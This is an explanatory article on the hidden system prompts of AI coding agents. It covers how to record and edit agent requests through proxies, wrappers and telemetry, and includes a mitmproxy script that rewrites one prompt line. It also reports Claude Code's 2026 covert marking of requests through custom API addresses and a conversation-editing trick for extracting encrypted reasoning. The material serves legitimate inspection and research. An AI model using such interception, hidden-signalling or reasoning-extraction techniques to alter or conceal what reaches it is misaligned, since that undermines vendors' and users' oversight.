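# How much AI coding agents depend on hidden system prompts, and how to observe it

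## What a coding agent sends to its model

A coding agent is a program that takes a software task in plain language, such as fixing a bug, and works through it by reading files, running commands and editing code on the user's computer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each combines a large language model with a program called the harness. The model usually runs on a vendor's servers and cannot open the user's files itself, so the harness does the reading, running and editing. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model.

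The harness sends requests to the model over the network through an interface called an API, which returns the model's output. It places the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, Claude Code's system prompt covers tool use, code style, the tone and length of replies, security and safety, and the working environment.

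Several harnesses can use the same model, each with its own prompt and tools, so an agent's behavior may come from the prompt, the model's training or the surrounding software. In *Same Model, Different Results*, Hodgson (2025) recorded Claude Code's requests and concluded that the work the harness does behind the scenes greatly affects the quality of the output. His recordings show how much the harness adds, but not how much each addition matters, because he ran no comparison with and without it.

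### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a user opens Codex CLI in a project folder and types "find out which test framework this project uses". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's own account of the program, describes what happens next. The harness first builds a request with three main fields, which InfoQ (2026) summarises: `instructions` holds the general rules for the agent, `tools` lists the actions the model may call, and `input` holds the messages. The `input` field starts with a description of the sandbox (the restrictions on what commands may touch) and of when to ask permission. This is followed by any extra instructions from the user's settings, the text of instruction files such as AGENTS.md, a short note giving the current folder and the type of shell, and finally the user's message.

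The model cannot answer from this, because nothing in it names a test framework. Instead it returns a tool call, a structured request to run a command. The command might be `cat package.json`, which prints the file where a JavaScript project lists its dependencies. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, then sends a second request containing everything in the first, followed by the model's reasoning in encrypted form, the tool call and the output. If the output lists Jest, a common JavaScript test framework, the model can now reply in an ordinary message. A reply without a tool call ends the turn and returns control to the user. If the user then asks how to run the tests, the next request will contain everything in the second request, plus the model's answer and the new question.

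This cycle is the agent loop, and it can be very small. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent named Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of code, compared with 33 for its system prompt. Valente explains that the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild the context every time, including the system prompt. The model has information from earlier steps only if the harness sends it again. Ark resends only the last four steps in full, with a short summary of earlier files and searches.

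Codex keeps the earlier text unchanged, so each request begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin explains that this lets the server reuse its earlier computation. So if the user changes the permissions during a session, Codex leaves the original permissions message in place and adds a new one further down, and the model receives both.

Since early 2026, network traffic has not always shown the full context being resent with each request. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes a persistent connection on which OpenAI's server keeps the earlier state in memory, and reports that Codex quickly moved most of its traffic there. In OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, the client sends only the new items and an identifier for the previous response. InfoQ found that by the ninth turn of a session, ordinary HTTP carried nearly ten times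 as much data per request. The model still works from the whole context, which the server now assembles using its own copy. The harness must still resend the `instructions` field for it to keep applying, because OpenAI's API reference notes that instructions from an earlier response do not carry over to the next one. Since a single message may contain only a fragment of the context, anyone recording the traffic needs the full series to see what the model received.

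### The layers of a request

Text from several authors reaches the model in a single stream, and the user sees little of it on screen.

| Layer | Who writes it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's developer | Nothing on screen |
| Tool definitions | The developer, and the makers of any tools the user adds | At most the names of the tools in use |
| Instruction files | The user or the user's team | The files themselves, on disk |
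| Reminders | The developer; the harness inserts them during the session | Usually nothing |
| Conversation history | The user, the model and the tools | Messages in full, tool output often as one line |
| Provider's added text | The company that serves the model | Nothing, even in recorded traffic |

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for these layers in a sample Claude Code session. Seven items load before the user types anything, totaling about 7,850 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The system prompt accounts for 4,200 of them. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45. By the time the agent has fixed the bug and summarized its work, the total has reached roughly 19,700 tokens, mostly because of the files it read, and the system prompt's share has fallen from over half to about a fifth. That share doesn't measure the prompt's influence, but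 the prompt does have to compete with more and more other text.

Tool definitions are an easily overlooked source of instructions. Each one gives a tool's name, description and input format. Hodgson extracted 18 built-in tools from Claude Code's requests, and their descriptions contain guidance on behaviour as well as format. For example, the description of AskUserQuestion lists situations in which to ask, such as when instructions are ambiguous. Deleting the system prompt but keeping the tools leaves this guidance in place.

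Coding agents send instruction files separately from the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, CLAUDE.md is sent as a user message directly after the system prompt, and Codex also sends instruction files with the user role. Bolin lists the roles in OpenAI's API, from most weight to least, as system, developer, user, and assistant, so a team's project rules rank the same as whatever the user types.

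The harness also adds reminders later in the conversation, where they are less obvious. Hodgson found that Claude Code attaches them to the end of tool results and user messages, between `system-reminder` tags. One contained a suggestion that the model use its to-do list and an instruction never to mention the reminder to the user. When the user switches on planning mode, the harness inserts a sterner text that forbids any edits. The full prompt, which Hodgson published separately in *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), states that the tags come from the system and bear no direct relation to the message around them. In the test-framework example, the tool result containing `package.json` could therefore also include a paragraph of Anthropic's instructions.

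When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness compacts the history by replacing the exchanges with a summary. In Claude Code, most of the startup material then reloads, including the project's main CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic warns that rules loaded only because the agent opened a certain file are lost in the summary. OpenAI's server sends Codex a compacted list that includes an encrypted item, so even a complete recording of Codex's traffic contains parts that nobody outside OpenAI can read. A session may also involve more than one system prompt. Claude Code can give research to a subagent, a second run of the model with its own history, a shorter system prompt (900 tokens in Anthropic's example) and a task description that the main model wrote.

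The provider also adds text after the request arrives. Bolin states that OpenAI's server decides the order of the first three items the model receives and controls the content of one of them, the system message. The client determines the other two, the tools and the `instructions` field, which holds Codex's system prompt. The developer Simon Willison saw the effect of the server's added text in August 2025. He asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, which the model could not have known from its training. He then supplied his own system prompt telling the model to speak French and got the right date in French, so his prompt had not replaced whatever text contained the date.

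This is good evidence that such a text existed, but its wording is less certain. Another user got GPT-5 to recite what looked like the whole text, including a setting for how wordy answers should be. Willison thought the recital was probably accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before, but he could not confirm it, and a model can make up instructions when asked for them. He also tested the bare API, but what OpenAI's server now adds to a request from Codex remains unknown.

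### What "hidden" means

Much of this text is publicly available, even though the agent does not display it. OpenAI keeps Codex's prompts in a public repository, with separate files for different models, and users can replace the prompt through a setting. Willison quotes a line from the GPT-5.5 instructions that tells the model never to talk about goblins unless they are clearly relevant. Gemini CLI's source is also public, and Barbaste and colleagues read it alongside that of Codex.

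Claude Code is closed software, but its harness runs on the user's machine and sends the system prompt from there. Anyone who controls the machine can therefore record the prompt, although Anthropic tells users, "You never see it." Willison intercepted it in October 2025, and Hodgson published the text as it stood on 9 December. Hodgson found that the session files Claude Code saves to disk lack much of what the harness inserts, which makes them a poorer source.

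A recording like this captures one version of a prompt that varies. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), written just after an accidental leak, stresses that developers generally assemble such prompts from parts, with many conditions determining which are included. Hodgson's copy, for example, names the model in use, Sonnet 4.5, and has a section on formatting links for the VS Code editor, which would make no sense in a plain terminal. A recording shows which parts were included in one session, but the full set of possible parts is in the source code, for which Barbaste and colleagues had to rely on a circulated snapshot.

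Text that a provider assembles on its servers does not appear in the client's code or traffic, so outsiders can only infer it from the model's responses, as Willison did with the date.

### Three things that may depend on the prompt

At least three aspects of an agent's behavior could depend on its system prompt. The first is whether it completes the task, for example whether the repaired code passes its tests. The second is how it works, including its style of reply, how much it does without asking, and the order of its steps. The third is which limits it respects, such as refusing certain requests or staying out of certain files. Hodgson's copy of the Claude Code prompt has instructions aimed at each, including for the model to watch for security flaws in the code it writes and fix them at once, to avoid emojis unless the user wants them, and to refuse help with denial-of-service attacks.

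An agent's success at tasks depends more on its system prompt if the prompt tells the model how to call tools. Ark's prompt lists the tools and prescribes the exact format for calling them. If the model breaks the format, Ark gives it one chance to correct the mistake before stopping with an error. Without that prompt, the agent would hardly function. Codex sends its tool definitions in a separate field, so the model can call tools whatever the instructions contain. Anthropic offers developers the loop behind Claude Code as a software library, the Agent SDK, which in September 2025 used an empty system prompt by default. The loop can evidently run without Claude Code's long prompt, but how well it performs that way would have to be tested.

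An agent may stay within its limits because it is following the prompt or because software prevents it from doing otherwise. Ark's prompt tells the model to use only paths inside the workspace, but its file tools also reject any path outside, so deleting the instruction would not let the agent out of the workspace. In Codex, the permissions message describes a sandbox that confines the built-in shell tool, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools the user adds from elsewhere.

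An instruction can affect one of the three without affecting another. Removing the line about emojis could alter the look of many replies without changing any test result. A benchmark of ordinary bug fixes might not detect the removal of the line about attacks, since none of its tasks would call for a refusal. An instruction can also be meant to affect a different category from the one its wording suggests. Valente noticed that Ark's model sometimes changed files it had never read, which made its patches more likely to fail, so he added a rule that it must read each file first. The rule is about the order of work, but he wrote it to improve the success rate. He does not report measuring whether it did.

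## How to record and change the requests an agent sends

To test whether a line of the system prompt matters, a user has to read the prompt as the agent sends it, then run the agent with that line changed. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session in the `.claude` folder of the user's home directory, but Zechner (2025) points out in *cchistory* that these transcripts leave out the system prompt and the tool definitions. They also leave out side requests, which Claude Code sent in 2025 to Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, for jobs such as titling the terminal window or checking whether a shell command contained a hidden second command.

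Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so a program that reads it can break on any release. A transcript is still the easiest way to reread what the user, the model and the tools exchanged. Anyone who wants to see the rest of what the agent sends has to record the request itself, usually with a reverse proxy, a forward proxy, a wrapper inside the client, or a gateway their employer runs.

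### A reverse proxy at the client's base address

Claude Code has a setting for the address of the model's API. With a reverse proxy, the user enters the proxy's address there. The agent then sends its requests to the proxy, which passes them on to the real API and returns the answers. The setting is an environment variable (a named value that a program reads when it starts) called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. For a proxy on the user's own machine, the setup has three steps:

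1. Start the proxy on a local port, say 8080, with `https://api.anthropic.com` as its destination.
2. In a terminal, run `export ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://localhost:8080`, then start `claude` from the same terminal.
3. Type `/status` and look for a line headed "Anthropic base URL". According to Anthropic, the line appears only when a custom address is in force.

The third step catches a common mistake, which is running the export in a terminal and then opening the editor from the dock. Anthropic notes that the export affects only that terminal and programs started from it, so the editor still connects directly and the log stays empty. The user needs no certificate, because the agent sends unencrypted requests to the proxy on the same machine, and the proxy encrypts them before forwarding them. The open-source tool claude-tap combines a local proxy of this kind with a viewer for the recorded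 requests.

The proxy receives the whole body of every request to the model, including the system prompt, tools and history. A few other calls bypass it. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists two that always go straight to Anthropic's server: a check on whether a faster mode is available, and a safety check on web domains before the agent fetches a page.

Using a custom address also changes the requests slightly, so a recorded session is not identical to an ordinary one. Claude Code uses a few diagnostics and defaults only on direct connections, and Anthropic says the set varies by release. For example, fine-grained tool streaming, which delivers a tool call's arguments piece by piece as the model writes them, is off by default behind a custom address. Claude Code has also marked requests that went through other servers. A fair comparison of two prompts therefore sends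 both through the same proxy.

Most failures come from how the proxy handles the model's reply. Claude Code reads the reply as a stream, and it stalls if the proxy holds the reply until it is complete. During long reasoning, small "ping" signals may be the only data the proxy receives. If the proxy drops them, Claude Code can time out partway through the reply.

### A forward proxy with a trusted certificate

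A forward proxy relays the agent's web traffic, which is still addressed to the vendor's server. Because that traffic is encrypted, the proxy can read it only by accepting the agent's encrypted connection itself and opening a second one to the server. To do this, it has to show the agent a certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity. The agent rejects the proxy's certificate unless the user has marked it as trusted.

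The firewall company Chaser Systems recorded seven agents this way for *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* between July and September 2025. Lucas Pye ran each agent alone in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was through mitmproxy, a free program for reading and altering web traffic. A script turned the decrypted traffic into searchable records. Every agent did the same tasks on a small Flappy Bird game, such as adding a leaderboard and committing the result.

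Pye routed traffic at the network level, so he did not have to rely on the agents' proxy settings. He had found that some components ignored those settings, including the part of an editor that fetches extensions and sometimes the agent itself. A recording that depended on the settings would have missed this traffic without showing an error.

Getting the agents to accept a certificate took a lot of trial and error. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI accepted it through the environment variables `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` and `SSL_CERT_FILE`. The editor Zed needed it in the operating system's list of trusted certificates. Cursor, another editor, needed that too, and two of its network features had to be switched off. These details apply to versions from the summer of 2025 and may have changed.

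A forward proxy captures more than a reverse proxy because it records traffic to every server. With default settings, Claude Code sent almost a thousand telemetry requests in one run, totalling 2.4 MB, which the user has to separate from the prompts. Codex contacted only one address for its own purposes. Decrypted traffic may still be unreadable. Cursor sends its data in Protobuf, a compact binary format, and much of what Chaser Systems recorded from it was unprintable characters.

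### A wrapper inside the client

claude-trace, which Zechner wrote, records requests inside the agent's own process. Zechner found that Claude Code uses Anthropic's standard programming library, which sends its requests through `fetch`, JavaScript's built-in function for web requests. claude-trace loads a short piece of JavaScript that wraps this function and writes each request and response to a file. The recording happens before encryption, so the user needs neither a certificate nor a different address. The output is a log and a web page that displays the conversation.

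Claude Code's `-p` option runs a single prompt without opening the interactive screen. Zechner ran it with the prompt "hello" and got one request and one response, which were enough to show the system prompt, the tools and whatever Claude Code had added to the first user message. The prompts in the program file are templates that Claude Code fills in when it runs, so he could not copy this text from there.

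A wrapper is more fragile than a proxy because it depends on how the client is built. If a new version sends some requests without calling the wrapped function, they will be missing from the log. The current Codex CLI is written in Rust and has no `fetch` to wrap. Zechner admits that better-informed people would have used a proxy, which doesn't depend on the client's programming language.

### An organisation's gateway

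A gateway is an intermediary that an organisation runs for all its developers. It keeps the key to the model's API on a server, gives each developer a separate credential and enforces budgets. Anthropic notes that it can also log every model request for compliance, so a company with a gateway may already have the recordings. Claude Code puts a session identifier in each request's header, the block of technical details sent before the body, so the operator can group a session's requests without opening their contents.

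Gateways often translate a request from one provider's format to another's, and translation errors can change how the agent works without stopping it. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used gateway, published an account of how it broke prompt caching for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Caching reuses earlier computation, which Codex makes possible by leaving old text unchanged. Reading text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, while writing it there costs 1.25 or 2 times as much as normal, depending on how long it is kept. When caching fails, the agent still answers, but the request costs more.

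Other faults affect the model's work more directly. Anthropic explains that a gateway can disable extended context or reasoning between tool calls by removing a header, again with no error. If results through a gateway differ from results over a direct connection, the gateway's changes to the request may be the cause.

Anthropic warns that a web firewall in front of the gateway may let short test requests through but reject real Claude Code sessions. This can happen because Claude Code's requests contain XML-style tags, which the firewall can mistake for an attack that injects scripts into a page.

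### Built-in telemetry

Claude Code can now save its own requests without an intermediary. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` turns on reporting to a destination the user chooses, and `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` selects how the reports are sent. `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` adds the full request, including the system prompt, messages and tools.

Setting this last variable to `1` puts the body inside a log event and, by default, cuts it off at 60 KB. That is too short for many sessions. Chaser Systems found that most of Claude Code's requests ran to 200 or 300 KB in 2025. Setting the variable to `file:` followed by a folder name saves each whole body in its own file. Recent versions also keep an index that matches every response with its request. If Claude Code retries a request with different parameters, both attempts appear. Anthropic redacts the model's reasoning,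 so it does not appear.

This is the simplest method for someone who only wants to read Claude Code's prompt, and it doesn't change the direct connection. But it relies on the client's own record of what it sent, whereas a proxy gives an independent copy of what left the machine.

| Method | System prompt and tools | Side requests to models | Traffic to other servers | Can change a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
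| Session transcript | No | No | No | No |
| Reverse proxy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forward proxy | Yes, if the format is readable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| claude-trace | Yes | Yes | Only through `fetch` | No, it only records |
| Organisation's gateway | Yes | Yes | No | Only by the operator |
| Built-in telemetry | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### A worked example: one rule about comments

Suppose a user wants to know whether a rule about code comments has any effect. The recorded prompt includes the line "Do not add comments to code unless the user asks." (The wording here is invented, and real prompts differ by version.) The user has set up a reverse proxy with mitmproxy and sends one short prompt through it. The body of the main request has four fields to read:

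- `model` names the model. A side request may name a different one, so this field helps to find the main conversation.
- `system` holds the system prompt as a list of text blocks. The first is a short attribution block with the client's version number and a fingerprint derived from the conversation.
- `tools` lists the tool definitions.
- `messages` holds the conversation, starting with the user's message and whatever Claude Code added to it. For Claude Opus 4.8 and later models, some reminders appear here as separate messages with the role `system`.

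Before changing the line, the user should search the entire body for the same rule worded differently, because developers repeat rules. Zechner found that Anthropic had added a rule against emojis to both the system prompt and the descriptions of the Edit and Write tools. Someone who deleted only the copy in the system prompt might have seen no change and wrongly concluded that the model ignored the rule.

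A short script for mitmproxy can then make the change and keep a copy of the result:

```python
import json

OLD = "Do not add comments to code unless the user asks."
NEW = "Add a one-line comment above each function you write."

def request(flow):
    if not flow.request.path.startswith("/v1/messages?"):
        return
    body = json.loads(flow.request.text)
    hits = 0
    for block in body.get("system", []):
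        hits += block["text"].count(OLD)
        block["text"] = block["text"].replace(OLD, NEW)
    if hits:
        flow.request.text = json.dumps(body)
    with open("sent.jsonl", "a") as log:
        log.write(json.dumps({"hits": hits, "body": body}) + "\n")

def responseheaders(flow):
    flow.response.stream = True
```

The user saves the script as `edit.py` and starts the proxy with `mitmdump --mode reverse:https://api.anthropic.com -p 8080 -s edit.py`. Its last line passes the model's answer on as it arrives, which prevents the stall described earlier. The log keeps only request bodies because the headers contain the user's credential.

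The script changes text inside a block but keeps the number and order of the blocks, because rearranging them is risky. Anthropic's server removes the attribution block if it arrives first and unchanged. Anthropic warns that if a proxy merges this block with the ones after it, the server treats the merged text as attribution and discards all of it. The agent would then run with no system prompt, and any change in its behaviour would come from the missing prompt rather than the script's edit.

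To confirm the edit, the user checks that `hits` is 1 for requests in the main conversation. It should be 0 for side requests and for requests from any subagent whose prompt lacks the rule. The user can also compare the edited request with the copy saved by Claude Code's built-in telemetry, which records the request before the proxy changes it. The `system` fields should differ in only one line.

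The edit must also stay the same for the whole session. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the client sends back with each later request. On recent models, the API may check that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages still match those that produced each block. If they don't, it rejects the request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then removes the earlier reasoning, tries again and leaves that reasoning out of every later request. If a user switches the edit on halfway through a session, the model could lose its earlier reasoning without the user noticing. The proxy should therefore apply the edit from the first message, and each version of the prompt needs its own new sessions.

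An edit that varies from one request to the next would also make caching ineffective. Anthropic's sample session reached 19,700 tokens. Reading a request of that size entirely from the cache costs as much as 1,970 ordinary input tokens. Writing it all to the cache again costs as much as 24,625 at the lower of LiteLLM's cache-write prices, or 12.5 times as much as reading it. A fixed edit incurs the extra cost only once, when the new version is first cached.

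To compare the two versions, the user could run ten small tasks, each with tests, three times per version, for 60 sessions in total. Every session starts from the same copy of the project, with the same instruction files, model and version of Claude Code. For the original version, the user sets `NEW` to the same text as `OLD`, so that both sets of requests pass through identical code. The user alternates between the versions so that a change on the provider's servers during the test is less likely to affect only one of them.

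The share of added lines that are comments shows whether the model followed the rule, and the number of tasks that pass their tests shows whether the rule affected success. Model output varies even when nothing has changed, so the three repeats of each task show how large a difference chance can produce. If repeats of the same version differ as much as the two versions do, the experiment has not detected an effect.

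### Vendors' limits on altered requests

The check on reasoning blocks is a security measure. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that editing the earlier part of a conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic's usage policy and terms of service prohibit training other models on Claude's output without permission, but people who do so have used this technique on an industrial scale. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

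Anthropic acknowledges that there are legitimate reasons to modify a conversation and supports ways to do it. A developer can give a new instruction partway through by appending a message with the role `system`, which Anthropic says the model treats with the authority of the system prompt. The earlier text stays unchanged, so the existing reasoning remains valid.

The compatibility guide recommends that gateway operators inspect requests without modifying them, because some fields work only with a particular header, and rewriting the body can separate the two and cause an error. Anthropic also does not support using Claude Code with other companies' models through any gateway.

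An employer can also block personal proxies. Anthropic states that if an administrator sets the base address centrally, a developer cannot override it from the terminal. A separate setting makes Claude Code refuse any session that would send requests to a different address, including a developer's own proxy. On a machine with these settings, a developer needs the organisation's agreement to run experiments like the one above.

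### Supported ways to change the prompt

Some agents let the user change the prompt without modifying requests in transit. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with models from many companies, the user can specify a text file in the configuration to use as an agent's prompt. To test the comment rule, the user could keep two files that differ in one line and switch between them.

Anthropic's Agent SDK, which provides Claude Code's loop as a software library, lets a developer replace Claude Code's system prompt or add text to the end of it. Adding text is simpler, but the original rule against comments would stay in place before the new rule, so the result would partly depend on how the model handles the contradiction. Replacing the whole prompt avoids this. However, a prompt copied from a recording keeps the old values of details that Claude Code normally fills in for each session,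 such as the current folder.

Recording the request is still worthwhile with a supported option, because the harness adds tools, instruction files and reminders that the option doesn't show. The SDK runs the same program as Claude Code and therefore produces the same telemetry, so a developer can set a custom prompt and save the resulting requests without a proxy.

### What a recording on the user's machine leaves out

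Cursor may assemble its system prompt on its own servers, where a recording made on the user's machine can't capture it. In a recording by Chaser Systems, Cursor's most frequent requests held little more than an identifier, while larger, less frequent ones carried the user's prompts and much of the model's output. Chaser Systems could not decode everything, so it is unclear whether the requests lacked a system prompt or contained one that it couldn't read.

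A recording also misses text that the provider adds after the request arrives, such as the date, which GPT-5 could state even though the request didn't include it. Recordings can also contain text that the model never received, such as the attribution block that Anthropic removes. Claude Code can ask the API to clear old tool results from the conversation, in which case the server uses an edited copy while the client keeps sending the full history. A tool definition may also be marked so that the model doesn't receive it until it searches for that tool. In these cases, counting the words in a recorded request would overestimate how much text the model received.

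A recording can show that a rule reached the model and what the model did next, but not the model's full reasoning about the rule. Anthropic states that the readable text in a reasoning block is a summary and never the raw chain of thought, and many models omit even the summary by default.

The log includes requests from subagents, which can be hard to tell apart from the rest. Claude Code attaches an identifier to each subagent's requests, and a second one identifying the parent if another subagent started it. It can also label each request as part of the main conversation, a subagent's work, a compaction or a side task, but these labels are off by default when requests go to a custom address. Without this information, someone might mistake a subagent's shorter prompt for a new version of the main one.

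A recording also goes out of date quickly. Zechner compared Claude Code releases from 1.0.0 to 1.0.67 and found changes to the system prompt, the tool definitions and the text added to the user's first message. Anyone who publishes a recorded prompt should include the Claude Code version and the model. A complete recording has the version in the attribution block and the model in the `model` field.

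### Credentials and private code in the logs

A full recording can contain credentials that let someone take over an account. Anthropic notes that if a user sets only the base address and stays logged in to a Claude subscription, the header of each request includes the login token. A proxy that saves headers therefore saves the token, and a proxy run by someone else gives that person access to it. Chaser Systems' published examples include a Cursor header with what appears to be a complete access token.

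Request bodies can also contain secrets. For one task, Pye asked each agent for the contents of the file that stores the user's keys to Amazon's cloud services. Codex read the file without asking for confirmation, and Claude Code usually read it after one confirmation. Once a key is in the conversation, every later request includes it with the rest of the history, so deleting one log entry does not remove it from the log. The same is true of private source code that the agent has read.

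Claude Code ignores settings in a project's own files that would turn on telemetry export, choose its destination or capture content. A downloaded project therefore can't use those settings to start recording the person who opens it.

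## How Claude Code marked requests sent through other servers

For about three months in 2026, recording Claude Code through a reverse proxy could change the prompt being recorded. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) published the code responsible on 30 June. When the user set a non-standard API address, Claude Code could alter the line of its system prompt that gives the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." It could replace the apostrophe with a lookalike character and the hyphens with slashes, depending on the address and the computer's time zone. Hiding information in ordinary-looking text like this is a form of steganography.

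Thereallo, a web developer, found the code while inspecting version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with exposing it first. According to the technology site KOCPC, LegitMichel777 became curious because Claude Code disabled its Remote Control feature behind a proxy.

### What the code checked

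The function first read `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting that directs Claude Code to a reverse proxy or gateway. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the function left the date line alone. Otherwise it made three checks:

- **Domain:** does the host name match an entry on a list of domains, or end in one? Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries. They include Chinese companies such as Baidu and ByteDance, and apparent resellers of Claude such as `claude-opus.top`. The first entry is `cn`, so any address ending in `.cn` matched.
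- **Keyword:** does the host name contain one of 11 keywords, such as `deepseek`, `moonshot` or `zhipu`? Most of them refer to Chinese AI companies.
- **Time zone:** is the computer set to Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi?

Schmalbach found that the function did not look up the user's IP address or check for a VPN. A developer in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic got the ordinary line, while a developer in Berlin whose company ran a gateway at a `.cn` address got a marked one. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) is therefore only partly accurate in describing the marking as a tracker of users in China.

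Anthropic disguised both lists in the program file. It combined each character's numeric code with the number 91 using XOR, a reversible operation, and then encoded the result as base64 text. For example, XOR with 91 turns `cn` into `85`, and applying it again restores `cn`. The disguise is easy to undo, but it prevents a plain text search for "deepseek" from finding the list.

### Eight versions of the date line

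The domain and keyword checks together selected one of four apostrophes. Except for the first, the addresses below come from Schmalbach's run of the function on his own machine. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) lists the bytes that represent each apostrophe in a file.

| Host name matches | Example address | Apostrophe | Unicode number | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
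| Neither list | `http://localhost:8080` | ' | U+0027 | `27` |
| Domain list only | `https://proxyai.com` | ’ | U+2019 | `e2 80 99` |
| Keyword list only | `https://api.deepseek.com` | ʼ | U+02BC | `ca bc` |
| Both lists | `https://deepseek.cn` | ʹ | U+02B9 | `ca b9` |

The date used slashes in the two Chinese time zones and hyphens in all others. Four apostrophe characters and two separators give eight possible date lines, enough to encode three yes-or-no answers. For `deepseek.cn` in the Shanghai time zone, where all three answers are yes, Schmalbach's run produced "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30."

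One of the eight is the ordinary date line, so seeing it does not prove that the connection was direct. For example, a proxy at `localhost`, like the one in the experiment on code comments, matches neither list. A developer in London who used it would have had the ordinary line, while one in Shanghai would have had slashes in the date.

The mark was part of the prompt, so whoever ran the server at the custom address received it first. Schmalbach notes that Anthropic would receive it only if that server forwarded the full prompt. If the server passed the request to another company's model instead, the mark might never reach Anthropic.

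The evidence for the mechanism is strong, because Schmalbach and Thereallo published matching analyses of the code and an Anthropic engineer confirmed the mechanism's purpose. However, Schmalbach captured no live traffic, and Thereallo's own settings would have produced the ordinary line. Their work shows what the program would write, but not how Anthropic's servers used it.

### Affected versions

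Schmalbach found a plain date line in version 2.1.90 and the marking function in 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. The Decoder dates 2.1.91 to 2 April 2026. Agentpedia reports that security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. The versions in between probably also marked requests.

It is less clear which release removed the function. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the team had merged the change and that the next day's release should complete the removal. The security vendor Penligent gives the expected date as 1 July. Agentpedia says 2.1.197 removed it, but Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.197*, are dated 30 June and mention only a new default model, Claude Sonnet 5. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) dates that version to the evening of 29 June, before Thereallo's post. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198*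 (2026) dates the next version to 1 July, which fits Shihipar's timeline better.

Penligent points out that Anthropic has not published a technical account of the affected versions, the processing on its servers or the exact release that fully removed the marking. It is therefore worth checking the date line in any recording made with Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.197.

### Anthropic's explanation and the criticism

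Shihipar called the marking "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation (training one model on another's output). He added that Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marks for a while. The earliest version known to contain them came out on 2 April, so "March" may refer to work before the release.

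The lists support this explanation, since their keywords include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic accused these three companies in February 2026 of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resale was also a problem, and Belanger cites a Washington Post finding that resellers offered subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12.

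Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious and accepted that Anthropic had reason to look for resellers, but objected that Anthropic had not told users. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented telemetry field or described the check in its release notes. According to The Decoder, the notes for 2.1.91 did not mention it.

A practical argument for secrecy is that a reseller can delete a field it knows about. Thereallo replied that the hidden version was also trivial to defeat by changing the host name or time zone, or by modifying the program. In that case, it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. This argument is convincing for resellers who had studied the code. Others had no reason to change their host names until someone published the lists, so the marks may have identified some of them in the first three months, but Anthropic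 has not released any results.

On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) added a labelled field, `anthropic.custom_base_url`, to Claude Code's OpenTelemetry data. This is roughly the kind of field Thereallo suggested, but users and their employers choose where that data goes, so it doesn't replace a signal sent to Anthropic.

The discovery also led Alibaba to ban its staff from using Claude Code. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reported in the South China Morning Post on 3 July that the company had put the program on its list of high-risk software. A Reuters report, in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), confirmed the ban, citing a person familiar with the order. Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives the starting date as 10 July and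 quotes a company notice about "back-door risks".

The published function only writes a mark into a request that the program was already sending. It does not provide a back door, which normally means a hidden way into a system. Alibaba had other reasons to be concerned, since its domain `alibaba-inc.com` was on the list, and Belanger reports that Reuters' source mentioned legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught the company breaking its terms.

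### How recording can change the prompt

To record Claude Code through a reverse proxy, the user has to change the setting that triggered the marks. Anyone who published a prompt recorded this way as the one every user receives could therefore have gotten the date line wrong. The 2025 recordings by Hodgson, Willison, Zechner and Chaser Systems predate the feature, so it did not affect them.

No published test shows that these marks changed the model's behaviour. They altered at most three characters in a prompt of several thousand tokens. The model might copy a date with slashes into a file it was writing, but nobody has reported this. Anthropic's servers could also have handled marked requests differently, for example by limiting them, but there is no evidence of that either.

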